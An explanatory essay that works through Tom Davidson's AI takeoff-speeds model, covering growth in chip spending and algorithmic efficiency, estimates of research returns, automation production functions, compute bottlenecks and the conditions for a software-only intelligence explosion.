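- TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of the most advanced chips, increased its revenue by 14% a year from 2011 to 2021, and by 29% a year from 2019 to 2021. But a single company can grow by taking staff and customers from its rivals.
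- Munitions output in the countries that fought the Second World War mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year. Chips have a much more complicated supply chain, and wartime governments could convert existing factories.
- A chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories doubled in that time, production would grow by 14% to 35% a year.

Davidson took these as weak evidence for 15–30%, 20–30% and 10–25% respectively. The average of the three midpoints is 22%. He gave less weight to the semiconductor industry's overall revenue, which had grown by only 6% a year from 2012 to 2020, because he expected demand to be much higher after wake-up. Anything below 10% or above 40% would have surprised him.

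Davidson assumed that spending on hardware research would grow by 17% a year after wake-up, up from about 4%. American spending on defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and spending on space research grew by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. More recently, research spending grew by 19% a year at Nvidia and 17% a year at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. For software research he chose 25% a year, because the field was smaller and its spending was already growing by about 20%.

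Davidson expected the share of the world's chips that developers use for a single training run to grow faster than any of these. Drew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that the world's discrete graphics processors could perform about 2e28 FLOP if they ran continuously for a year. Davidson thought that one training run might use at most a tenth of that, for instance by occupying 30% of all chips for four months. This limit of 2e27 FLOP is about a thousand times the largest run of 2022. It is ten times higher if ordinary processors in phones and computers are included.

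Davidson expected most of this room for larger training runs to disappear before takeoff began. By 2030, spending on the largest run might rise 400-fold while the world's stock of chips rose only fivefold, leaving one or two orders of magnitude. If the effective FLOP gap were also small, a company could cross most of it by buying up chips. In Davidson's example, a developer reserves most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and trains a model 100 times larger than any before it. One way to prevent this is to scale up early, while AI is still fairly weak, so that no room is left later. He did not recommend doing so, partly because larger training runs might bring on wake-up sooner.

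### Why progress on chips picks up slowly

With r at 5.2, 17% annual growth in research should eventually make FLOP per dollar grow by 88% a year. But FLOP per dollar depends on cumulative research, which responds slowly to a change in annual spending.

Suppose annual research spending has grown by 5% a year for a long time, so that cumulative spending is 20 times the current annual amount (1 ÷ 0.05). If annual spending switches to 17% growth, it will be 3.9 times higher after eight years, but cumulative spending will be only 1.85 times higher, because most of it still dates from before the change. Cumulative spending will then be growing by about 10.5% a year, which agrees with Davidson's statement that its growth passes 10% only after about eight years. FLOP per dollar will be growing by about 55% a year, up from 26% at the start.

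Davidson suspected that this made the model too slow. Companies might respond to wake-up by doubling their research budgets at once, which would shorten the delay, but he was not sure the field could use so much extra money well. The delay is much shorter for software, because its research spending was already growing almost as fast as he expected it to grow later.

### From four OOMs to eight years

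To turn a continuous growth rate into OOMs per year, one divides by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. At the start, the four growth rates are 22% for chip spending, 26% for FLOP per dollar, 31% for algorithms (1.25 × 25%) and, in Davidson's summary, 72% for the share of chips in the largest run:

(22% + 26% + 31% + 72%) ÷ 2.3 = 0.66 OOMs a year

Davidson gives this as about 0.7. Once the share reaches its limit, only the other three terms keep growing. FLOP per dollar grows by an average of about 40% over the first eight years, so

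(22% + 40% + 31%) ÷ 2.3 = 0.40 OOMs a year

He assumed that the rising share would cover one of the four OOMs. The other three terms have to cover the rest:

3 OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs a year = 7.5 years, or about 8

The summary describes the share as growing about threefold a year, "growth rate of 72%", but the threefold figure is an error. Davidson's growth rates are continuous, so 72% means a factor of e^0.72, or 2.05, each year. Tripling would be a rate of 110%, which would make the initial speed 0.8 OOMs a year instead of his 0.7. The 72% rate also fits his remark that the share takes about three years to cover one OOM, since this takes 3.2 years at 72% and only 2.1 at 110%. The error probably comes from the full report, which first guesses one OOM every two years, close to tripling each year, and then uses 75% when it adds up the terms.

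The error hardly matters for a gap of four OOMs, because the share contributes one OOM either way and only reaches it sooner at the higher rate. It matters more for a very small gap, since crossing one OOM would take about 1.5 years at 72% and 1.2 years at 110%.

The simulation models the same human investment in more detail, which lengthens takeoff to about 12 years. For example, it includes the delay between designing a better chip and producing it, and it distinguishes the chips made each year from the total stock, which grows more slowly at first.

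### Later estimates of algorithmic progress

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the most dated part of this calculation. Davidson's continuous rate of 31% means that efficiency rises by a factor of 1.36 each year. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2023. That is a continuous rate of 110%, more than three times Davidson's.

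Several people have since tried to update this figure, mostly by comparing the computation different models needed to reach the same level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale of capability and fits a statistical model to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models released from 2023 to 2025 and fits a line through those that reached each level with the least training computation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho reviewed the evidence and gave a personal best guess for all training, including the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason.

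| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, after wake-up | 1.36× | 31% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3× | 110% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 180% |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10× | 230% |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 280–410% |

With everything else in Davidson's calculation unchanged, the eight years shrink to about four if efficiency triples each year, and to about two and a half if it grows tenfold each year.

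The estimates are very uncertain. Ho's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year, and companies rarely publish how much computation they used. Comparing individual models can also give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. Compounded over a year, that monthly gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months, which seem to agree more closely but measure different things. One comes from training data, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from prices adjusted for cheaper hardware.

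Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured algorithmic progress comes from better training data, including data written by other AI models, rather than from better algorithms. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed about 3% of the computation, excluding what was used to train BERT itself. Such gains count as algorithmic efficiency in Davidson's identity. Developers now spend billions of dollars on data, and a count of researchers doesn't include that spending.

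### Whether the gains depend on scale

The identity also multiplies algorithmic efficiency by physical compute, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by replacing components of a small modern language model with older versions and measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same score. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that was common in language research before 2017. Even after adding estimates for untested changes, such as better data, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000 times for 2012 to 2023.

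The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated the following gains:

- 352 times from switching from LSTMs to early transformers
- 3.7 times from Chinchilla scaling, the better balance between model size and data
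- 2.6 times from all the improvements that work equally well at any scale

These multiply to roughly 3,400, within a factor of seven of the 22,000. The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. On this account, efficiency rose about 2.1-fold a year largely because developers kept training bigger models, which increased the benefit of two discoveries they had already made.

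The rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts, which runs only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't rise relative to ordinary transformers, because mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every size.

Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but has doubts about the experiments, which were tiny by current standards. The LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, and the conclusions concern training runs about five orders of magnitude larger. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if they were tuned as carefully as transformers have been. When they varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But capabilities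 also improved in the year before Epoch AI's review without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale does. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed.

What this means for the future depends on why the gains favoured large training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate an extreme case with the formula

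capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is greater than T, better algorithms achieve nothing until developers have more compute. But they also suggest a less restrictive explanation. Developers knew that training runs would keep growing, so they may simply have looked for algorithms that suited large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other kinds and find them.

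Scale-dependence is a moderate problem for Davidson's eight-year calculation. Training runs grow throughout the period, so the gains that come with scale continue, and the total may be about right even if the split between algorithms and chips is wrong. However, physical compute grows more slowly once the share of the world's chips used for training reaches its limit. Progress in algorithms could then slow too, and the calculation leaves out this possible slowdown.

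### Later estimates of r

Faster algorithmic progress does not necessarily mean a higher r, since research has also been growing faster than Davidson assumed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r much as he did, by dividing one growth rate by the other, which is valid as long as progress has been steady. They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year, and they assume that research input tripled too, since both the staff of the leading companies and the supply of chips had been growing at about that rate. This gives an r of 1:

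ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

With Ho's figure of ten times a year and the same growth in research, r would be 2.1. Both values lie within Davidson's range of 0.8 to 5.

Other methods give similar numbers. A 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues looked at several kinds of software, including computer vision and computer chess. *GATE* (2025), a later economic model of AI automation, puts their result at about 1.25 and uses it as its default. Davidson's figure is also 1.25, though he got it by halving a different estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers the same study inconclusive on whether r is above 1, which it must be for software progress to keep accelerating by itself.

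More recent estimates of λ have not settled that. Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the 90% intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one lies wholly above 1. The central estimates average 1.4. Taken at face value, this means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, the opposite of a parallelisation penalty. That seems unlikely, and it suggests that the data constrain the ratio λ/β better than they constrain λ or β separately.

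Chan and colleagues describe errors in both directions in estimates of r. Compute and algorithms improved together, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger training runs, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out progress after the first stage of training, which would make r too low. The number of people publishing papers is also a poor measure of research at companies that publish little.

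The biggest difference comes from whether computation counts as a research input, since developers need chips to test their ideas. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from the growth of AI companies. Algorithmic efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 110% a year, staff at 85% and computing power at 130%. If staff are the only input, r is about 1.3. If computing power makes up two-thirds of research input, the combined input grew by about 115%, and r is just under 1:

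1.1 ÷ (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) = 0.96

That is the return when staff and computing power grow together, as they do in Davidson's eight-year calculation. If only the number of researchers grows, just a third of the input is growing, and the effective return falls to about 0.3.

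## How automation speeds up research and the economy

The eight-year estimate assumes that people do all the research. In the full model, AI takes over research and other work a few tasks at a time, so each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. In Davidson's simulations, this shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

He described the change by starting from its two ends. At first, the amount of software research done in a year depends on L, the number of people doing it. Once AI can do every research task, it depends on C, the effective compute that developers use to run AI researchers. In between, AI does a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest:

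research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. It comes from dividing research into many equally important tasks and multiplying together the effort put into each. Neglecting one task therefore lowers the result, and putting no effort into it makes the result zero.

Since the growth rates of multiplied quantities add up,

g(research input) = (1 − f) × g(L) + f × g(C)

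Effective compute grows much faster than the number of researchers, so research speeds up as f rises. Davidson used a round figure of 100% a year for g(C), the growth rate of effective compute. At that rate, AI adds f × 100% a year to the growth of research input. When f reaches 0.25, this equals the 25% a year he expected from human investment.

That threshold is approximate. Growth in human effort matters less as AI takes over, and accounting for this moves the crossover to f = 0.2, where 0.2 × 100% and 0.8 × 25% both equal 20%. The calculation also omits the one-off gain when AI takes over another task and starts doing far more of it than people could. However, the remaining human tasks may slow research more than this formula implies. Davidson guessed that a realistic figure was about 0.35.

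Better software helps research in two ways. It increases the effective compute in the largest training run, which makes AI capable of more tasks, and it lets developers run more copies of the AI on tasks it can already do. Better chips have the same two effects, but only after someone has manufactured them.

### Adding machines and equipment

Designing chips takes laboratories and test equipment as well as thought, and producing goods takes even more machinery. Davidson added physical capital, K, to the formula for each:

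hardware research input = K^0.3 × L^(0.7 × (1−f)) × C^(0.7 × f)

world output = K^0.5 × L^(0.5 × (1−f)) × C^(0.5 × f)

The exponent on K is capital's share of total income. Davidson treated the half of world income that goes to labour as payment for cognitive work. He admitted this share was too high for the world as a whole, but he was mainly interested in the semiconductor industry.

AI cannot replace the capital, so it has less effect on the growth of hardware research and output than on software research. With effective compute again growing at 100% a year, the crossover points are:

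| | Growth added by AI | Growth from human investment | AI matches human investment at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | f × 100% | 25% | f = 0.25 |
| Hardware research | f × 70% | 17% | f ≈ 0.25 |
| Spending on chips | f × 50% | 22% | f ≈ 0.45 |

The last row uses the formula for world output because Davidson assumed that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds a percentage point to the growth of spending on chips. If AI raises the growth of world output from 3% to 5%, for example, spending on chips grows by 24% a year instead of 22%. He considered this cautious, since companies would probably use AI to make chips before using it for most other things. The model also leaves out AI doing research in other fields, such as medicine or materials, which would speed up economic growth further.

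The effect on the economy is still very large. Once f reaches 0.6, AI adds 30 percentage points to the annual growth rate of world output, about ten times the present rate. If f rose quickly from below 0.1 to above 0.8, the time world output takes to double could fall from about 20 years to about two.

### Bottlenecks between tasks

The Cobb–Douglas formula has an implausible consequence. If AI does half the tasks, then running enough copies of it can increase research without limit, even though people still do the other half. The simulation therefore uses a more general formula, the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three of these, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In its simplest form, with equally important tasks,

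output = [average of (input to each task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At ρ = 1, one task can completely replace another, and at ρ = 0 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is negative, the scarcest inputs limit output, and the limit gets lower as ρ becomes more negative. Davidson's best guess was −0.5.

Suppose people put one unit of effort into every task, so that output is 1, and then AI takes over a share x of the tasks. People move to the remaining tasks, which now get 1/(1−x) units each. If AI does just as much on each of its tasks, output rises to 1/(1−x).

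With an unlimited number of AIs, the input to the automated tasks becomes infinite. An infinite number raised to a negative power is zero, so those tasks drop out of the average, and only the human tasks limit output:

maximum output = [(1−x) × (1/(1−x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, the exponent is 3, so automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8. Output doubles because people concentrate on the remaining half, and it grows by a further factor of up to 4 because AI does the automated half in abundance. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64.

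How close output gets to the maximum depends on how many AIs are running. With half of the tasks automated, the two formulas give the following results:

| AI effort per task, relative to people's | Output, Cobb–Douglas | Output, CES with ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 20 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 8 |

Davidson expected research to get much of the available boost from automation, because developers would pay for a great many AI researchers. In the simulation, the share of the world's compute that runs AI software researchers rises to a cap of about 20% soon after wake-up. The boost also multiplies the effect of human investment, so if automation and human investment each double research input, the total rises fourfold. But automation increases the amount of research done per year, and the same amount of research produces less progress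 as the easier discoveries run out.

Davidson considered the evidence for ρ = −0.5 only weakly relevant, and the maximum is very sensitive to ρ. With half of the tasks automated, the maximum is 8 at ρ = −0.5, 4 at ρ = −1, and 32 at ρ = −0.25.

The structure of the calculation has more support than the number. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones uses a similar approach for fields from cancer treatment to software design. In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The share corresponds to x, the productivity to the relative effort of AI, and the strength of the bottlenecks to ρ.

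*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the effects of more efficient AI and more capable AI on AI research. Greater efficiency gets more AI work from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. With Davidson's value of ρ, an AI that does 90% of research tasks can multiply research by at most 1,000, however efficient it becomes. If it learns to do half of the remaining tasks, the maximum rises to 8,000. Lasting acceleration therefore depends on AI continuing to take over new tasks.

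Davidson also assumed that research on software and chips is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already do 40% of the tasks in this research, which makes takeoff faster.

### Limits from equipment and experiments

Even after AI has automated every cognitive task, some work still depends on physical capital. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no additional machines would raise world output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. He set a higher limit for research because he thought billions of brilliant minds running at 100 times human speed could help research far more than the production of goods.

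In software research, physical compute takes the place of machinery because researchers need it for experiments. In the model, it performs a fixed share of the research tasks. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but they do not increase the amount of physical compute.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI researchers would otherwise work. In a rough estimate, Davidson supposed that 20,000 good researchers currently take two years to double algorithmic efficiency, or 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed that by the time AGI arrives, the easier ideas will be gone and a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years.

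He chose a fairly low training requirement for AGI, 1e32 2020-FLOP over four months. Afterwards, developers use a tenth of the same computing power for AI researchers, each of which needs 1e16 2020-FLOP per second. Four months is about 1e7 seconds, so

number of AI researchers = 1e32 ÷ 1e7 × 0.1 ÷ 1e16 = 100 million

time to double efficiency = 4 million ÷ 100 million = 0.04 years, or about two weeks

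Davidson's answer was about a month, though his figures imply half that. He left out the 60-fold advantage he expected AI to have over a human researcher, but he also ignored the parallelisation penalty, which could be severe with 100 million researchers working at once. At such speeds, he expected the supply of experiments to become an important constraint.

### When software progress sustains itself

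If experiments are not a constraint, better algorithms lead to more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the gain from added researchers outweighs this growing difficulty, algorithms improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, which is called a software-only singularity.

Davidson used an example to show which effect is stronger. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers need one year to double cumulative software research. This doubling makes algorithms 2^r times as efficient, by the definition of r, so the same chips can now run 1,000 × 2^r researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If r is above 1, more than twice as many researchers are available, so they finish in less than a year. If r is below 1, they take more than a year.

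| r | AI researchers after one doubling | Years for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,741 | 1, 1.15, 1.32, 1.52 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1.25 | 2,378 | 1, 0.84, 0.71, 0.59 |

These figures treat the number of researchers as constant during each doubling. With r at 1.25, Davidson's best guess, the doubling times never add up to more than 6.3 years, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means algorithms would become infinitely efficient by then. In practice, r would fall as algorithms approached physical limits, and progress would slow.

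With the parallelisation penalty, multiplying the number of researchers by 2^r multiplies their research by only 2^(r × λ). The condition for a singularity is then

r × λ > 1

This barely changes the conclusion, because assuming a stronger penalty also raises the estimate of r.

For hardware, the condition is 0.7 × r > 1, because AI cannot do the 30% of the work that depends on capital. Davidson's r of about 5 easily meets this condition, but the loop is slower because companies have to manufacture each new design before it can help. Software and hardware could also sustain an acceleration together when neither could alone.

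Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson consider AI that has just automated all AI research and doubles the quality of software in one month. With r at 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. With r at 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

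Even a singularity in algorithmic efficiency would count as slow by the ratio test that Davidson used for world output. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is more than half as long however high r is.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half.

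### Whether a shortage of experiments stops the loop

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that a shortage of compute for experiments would probably stop this loop early. They modelled AI research using the CES formula, with cognitive labour and compute as the two inputs. Nobody had a good estimate of ρ for this case, so they used Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of how easily labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson quotes and answers their argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

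If the two inputs have equal weight and compute stays fixed, the greatest possible speed-up is

2^(−1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.4, unlimited superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times faster than it is now, and that progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. Davidson's guess of a sixfold limit on world output implies almost the same ρ. Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would allow speed-ups of roughly 2 to 100 times.

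Davidson thinks these estimates overstate the bottleneck. They come from studies in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automation could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Bottlenecks also tend to look weaker over longer periods, once people have adapted their work to the new mix of inputs, and AIs doing research might adapt in days.

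His most direct argument is that the number of experiments developers can run isn't fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Algorithms also kept improving over the previous ten years, even though the world's chips could run considerably fewer experiments close in size to the largest training runs by the end of that period. This is evidence against the objection that the useful experiments are the ones near that size, which keeps growing.

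This is good evidence that researchers can learn from experiments much smaller than the largest training runs. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because the total compute available for experiments grew enormously over the same ten years. A reader of Davidson's post commented that this compute had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, while research labour had grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, a shortage of labour should have stalled progress by now. Davidson found this argument persuasive.

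He concluded that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he found a maximum speed-up of less than 10 implausible and one of less than 30 doubtful. This rests on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. The two ends of his range also lead to quite different results:

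| Increase in research labour | Speed-up with ρ = −0.2 | Speed-up with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 20 | 316 |

So even on his view, a shortage of compute could stop an acceleration in its later stages. He estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without any new hardware.

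### An attempt to measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the missing parameter from AI companies themselves. They express it as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ), so Davidson's ρ of −0.5 corresponds to a σ of about 0.67. The condition for a software-only singularity depends on σ:

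- Above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute, and the condition is the familiar r × λ > 1.
- At exactly 1, the condition is r × λ × (labour's share of research) > 1. If labour's share is a third, as in one of Ho and Whitfill's calculations, r × λ has to exceed 3.
- Below 1, compute puts a ceiling on research input. A singularity then needs progress to become so much easier as it accumulates that even a fixed number of people would produce one. Whitfill and Wu considered this fairly implausible.

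The last case rules out acceleration that continues indefinitely, but progress could still become many times faster before it reached the ceiling.

To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If a company reacts to such a change by using far more compute per employee, compute must be a good replacement for labour. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering staff, wages, training compute and the price of renting chips.

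Their main estimate of σ was 2.58, well above 1. They then replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the largest training runs. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large an experiment has to be.

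Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Their second calculation therefore assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the inputs it is supposed to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI that year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but changes in the ratio over time would.

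The main estimate is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They say all their alternative calculations give similar results, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

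How much automation speeds up research also depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large training runs. For Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a group at the University of Chicago reviewed past discoveries and ran some small tests. They found that the largest advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from smaller versions. This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most of the measured gain in efficiency came from changes that help more at larger scales. But Chan and colleagues, who describe the evidence on compute as mixed, point out that researchers can already make some predictions from very small training runs, and that more research could improve these predictions. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Whitfill and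 Ho attribute the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence.

### Other obstacles to self-sustaining progress

Training time, like compute, could limit the loop. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more, which is a long wait if algorithms are doubling in efficiency every month. Developers could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or use more efficient algorithms to shorten training. But efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the next model more capable.

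Coordination is another possible limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats useful research as whichever is smaller, the supply of research inputs or the amount that people or AI systems can coordinate productively. Coordination methods usually kept pace when research grew slowly, but they might not keep up with a sudden millionfold increase in AI researchers, although companies are already developing teams of AI agents that divide up a project. Davidson's parallelisation penalty covers part of this problem, but its exponent stays constant however quickly the workforce grows.

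AI may speed up only some parts of its own development. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount of compute at first, cutting one process's use to zero only halves the total. Progress speeds up briefly, then stops until AI can improve the other process too. They expect AI to help most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, such as in making a trained model run faster.

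Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration extends Davidson's, with three factors in place of one:

r × (effect of AI capabilities on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capabilities) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. In the example with 1,000 AI researchers, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research effort, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. If research also needs people or experiments that are in short supply, the second factor is smaller and r has to be higher.

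Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI progress was to sustaining itself in September 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, and calculated that progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimated that the actual gain had been about 9% per point since the first coding agents, and they found evidence that it had recently been rising.

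## The simulation and the public playground

During a takeoff, everything in these equations changes at once: AI takes over more tasks, spending rises, and new ideas get harder to find. Davidson knew of no simple way to solve the equations together, so the Full Takeoff Model solves them numerically. It calculates what happens in a short interval, then uses the results as the starting point for the next.

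### One step of the simulation

Each step begins with the largest training run. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates its size as

FLOP in the largest run = world's computing power × share used for the largest run

Multiplying this by algorithmic efficiency gives the run's effective compute. The program compares the result with the training requirement for each percentage of tasks to determine what percentage AI can now perform. Requirements are somewhat lower for research on software and chips, so the program tracks one percentage for this research and another for the rest of the economy.

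The program then checks whether enough copies of the AI can run to replace the people doing each task. The answer depends on how many people do the task, how much compute is available for running AI, how much of it one copy needs, and how much more work a copy does than a person. The number of copies needed changes during takeoff. If AI takes over email, for example, people may spend more time programming, so replacing them as programmers takes more copies. The program counts a task as automated once AI does so much of it that people are better off switching to other work.

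The number of copies is rarely a problem unless AI takes very little compute to train. For example, the chips from a four-month training run of 1e32 2020-FLOP could run ten billion copies of AI at the 20% mark. For the same reason, a large error in the model's workforce estimate matters little. The model starts with 1.6 million people working on AI software in 2022, which Davidson admitted was 10 to 100 times too many. He multiplied the world's population by the share of world output spent on this research, although these researchers earn far more than average.

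Next, the program divides labour, capital and compute among software research, hardware research and the production of goods and services. People spread their time evenly over the tasks that AI has not automated, so if five equally important tasks remain, each gets 20%. After wake-up, software and hardware research receive a growing share of the world's resources.

Each of the three activities has its own CES production function, a formula in which scarce inputs limit the total. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the results determine the capital, compute and automation available in the next step. Output of goods and services funds new capital and chips, hardware research raises FLOP per dollar, and software research raises algorithmic efficiency. Population and the economy's general productivity follow preset paths that, without AI, would make world output grow by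 about 3% a year.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the update for chips as

world's computing power next year = this year's + (world output × share spent on chips × FLOP per dollar)

If spending on chips is to grow by 22% a year while world output grows by 3%, the share of output spent on chips has to grow by 19% a year. This simplified equation doesn't account for old chips going out of use. The program then uses the new total to calculate a larger training run, and the next step begins.

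### The feedback loops

Progress reinforces itself through two loops. Bigger training runs let AI do more tasks, and extra compute puts more AIs on each task. The *Takeoff speeds report* traces both loops separately for algorithms, chips and world output, making six in all. In the loops through world output, a richer world spends more on chips, which allow larger training runs and more copies of AI, and these make the world richer still. Faster economic growth also means more physical capital, some of which goes into hardware research.

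The loops do not guarantee that progress always speeds up, because bottlenecks build up unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. Growth can also slow when the share of compute devoted to AI researchers stops rising, because their number then grows only as fast as the world's total effective compute.

### One turn of the software loop by hand

The simple Cobb–Douglas equation is enough to work through one turn. The figures here are an illustration, not results from the simulation. Suppose AI does half of the tasks in software research, human labour grows by 25% a year, and effective compute grows by 100%:

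growth of research input = 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 100% = 62.5%

With Davidson's r of 1.25, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows by

1.25 × 62.5% = 78% a year

If people did all the research, algorithmic efficiency would grow by 31% (1.25 × 25%). The full increase takes years because efficiency depends on cumulative research.

Faster progress in algorithms then makes effective compute grow faster too. Suppose 31 of the original 100 percentage points came from algorithms, and the other 69 stay the same. On the second turn, effective compute grows by 69% + 78% = 147% a year. Repeating the calculation gives the following growth rates:

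| | Effective compute | Research input | Algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the research | 100% | 25% | 31% |
| First turn | 100% | 62.5% | 78% |
| Second turn | 147% | 86% | 107% |
| Third turn | 176% | 101% | 126% |
| After many turns | 225% | 125% | 156% |

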